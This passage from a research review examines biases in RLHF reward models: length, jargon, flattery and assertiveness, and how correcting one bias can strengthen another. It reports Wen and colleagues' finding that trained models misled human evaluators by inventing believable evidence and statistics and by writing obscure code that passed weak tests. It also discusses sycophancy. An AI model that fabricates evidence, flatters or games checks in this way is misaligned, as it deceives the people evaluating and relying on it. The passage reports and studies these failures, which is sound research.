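The method worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but their choices matched people's barely more often than before. They seem to have learned to penalize length in general, rather than the particular long answers people dislike. For flattery and lists, there was little to correct, and the models' disagreement with people may even have increased.

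Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the reward models' rates to 45.2%, about 23% and 38.5%. It also lowered their scores on a standard test of reward models by about 0.9%. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models to see how its answers would change.

### Training that raises approval more than correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models and then had people judge the results. In one task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a preference model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments or one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

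In the other task, a coding model wrote programs. Students who checked programs for the researchers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward stood in for human approval, but it matched the students' judgements almost as well as the students matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

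For each task, people judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading questions had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes. All earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong answers approved before | After |
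|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

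Not all of that increase came from trusting wrong answers. If correctness didn't change at all, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors imply that evaluators approved more wrong answers, by

(15.6 + 6.0) / 2 = 10.8 points

of all answers, and rejected more right ones, by the other 4.8 points. So this training may also have made some correct answers less convincing. For the arena reward, the same calculation attributes the whole increase to wrong answers that people approved.

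People spent at least as long on the answers written after training, so less effort doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reward, 76% with the second and 90% with the third. The programming result is the least statistically certain (p = 0.049) because it depends on only ten students.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused the problem.

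We can't tell from the experiment how much tone or length contributed. The researchers read the answers and found that the untrained model sometimes defended one option at the start of an argument and the other at the end, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read. One passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set.

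The three-minute limit probably also made evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than most people can read in that time.

### Does the training make models sound more confident?

The evidence for assertiveness is weaker. Hosking and colleagues plotted average quality against average assertiveness for each model under each style instruction. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B came across as more assertive than Command 52B. Llama 2's developers trained it with reinforcement learning on scores for its own answers, while Command's developers fine-tuned it on preference scores. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved Llama 2's answers but increased their assertiveness even more.

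The researchers rightly call this preliminary. The two models had different developers, base models and training data, and one was four times the size of the other. Each trend line is based on only five averages. Both models had learned from human preferences, so the comparison is between two ways of using those preferences. Llama 2 changed its style more when told to, but this might only mean that it followed style instructions more closely. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

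The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues comes closer to this, because it tested one model before and after training. They used a newer reward model to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model. When they did not correct for length, the model's stated confidence stayed the same. This counts against the idea that such training always makes models more confident. However, the model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so any increase might have come earlier. The experiment also measured stated confidence, which is different from an assertive tone.

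### When correcting one cue strengthens another

The same researchers then tried to make the model's answers shorter by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

penalty = λ × number of tokens / 100

They used penalties with λ = 4 and λ = 8, repeating the training four times at each setting. This table compares the results with no penalty and with λ = 8.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
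| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination of the model's stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident, less accurate on trivia and worse at signaling which of its answers were right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

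Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model may favor several qualities that tend to occur together, such as length and confidence. When a penalty lowers the reward for longer answers, the language model can still increase its reward by sounding confident. Hedges also add length, so at the strongest penalty, a 15-token hedge reduces the reward by 8 × 15 / 100 = 1.2 points, although nobody set out to penalize hedging.

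That alone might explain the rise in confidence, without any pressure moving from one quality to another. Trivia accuracy may have fallen so much simply because a model that must be brief has less room to work out an answer. Whatever the causes, a developer who measured only length would have missed both changes and judged the correction a success.

Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers doesn't show whether the correction will help or do harm. The researchers prove that the same correction, with identical test results, can do either, depending on which language model the developers then train. They recommend using the reward model to train a language model or to select its highest-scoring answers, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in those answers. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that its correction had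 removed one bias without strengthening another.

They also retested two published corrections with five reward models. When they pooled all the answers, one correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. A pooled figure can hide this because it also reflects differences between questions.

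These results make Bharadwaj and colleagues' corrected reward models harder to judge. The researchers measured five features, and correcting three of them together leaves fewer features for a model to exaggerate instead. But they didn't measure confidence, and they tested the corrections only on existing answers.

Penalizing length could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their training experiment, however, penalizing length had no clear effect on flattery.

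### Models from 2025 and 2026

How much people like flattery also seems to depend on the situation. People were evenly split in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but participants in Cheng (2025) rated sycophantic answers as higher quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The answers also left them more convinced that they were in the right. Someone who wants support may value flattery more than a crowdworker comparing two answers to a stranger's question. If so, feedback from real users could push models toward flattery more strongly than the crowdworkers' choices suggest.

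The way developers combine people's choices may add to this. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for studies, reports on its research site that pooling everyone's preferences made the reward for sycophancy look more than twice its true size.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested automatic judges from 2024 and 2025, and none of these experiments had people rate a leading 2026 commercial model's tone and experts check its facts before and after its preference training. It is also unclear how far the 2024 results on approval apply to such models. Developers can train directly on correctness where a computer can check it, as with many math and coding problems, and this largely avoided the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Advice, summaries and explanations can rarely be checked this way.
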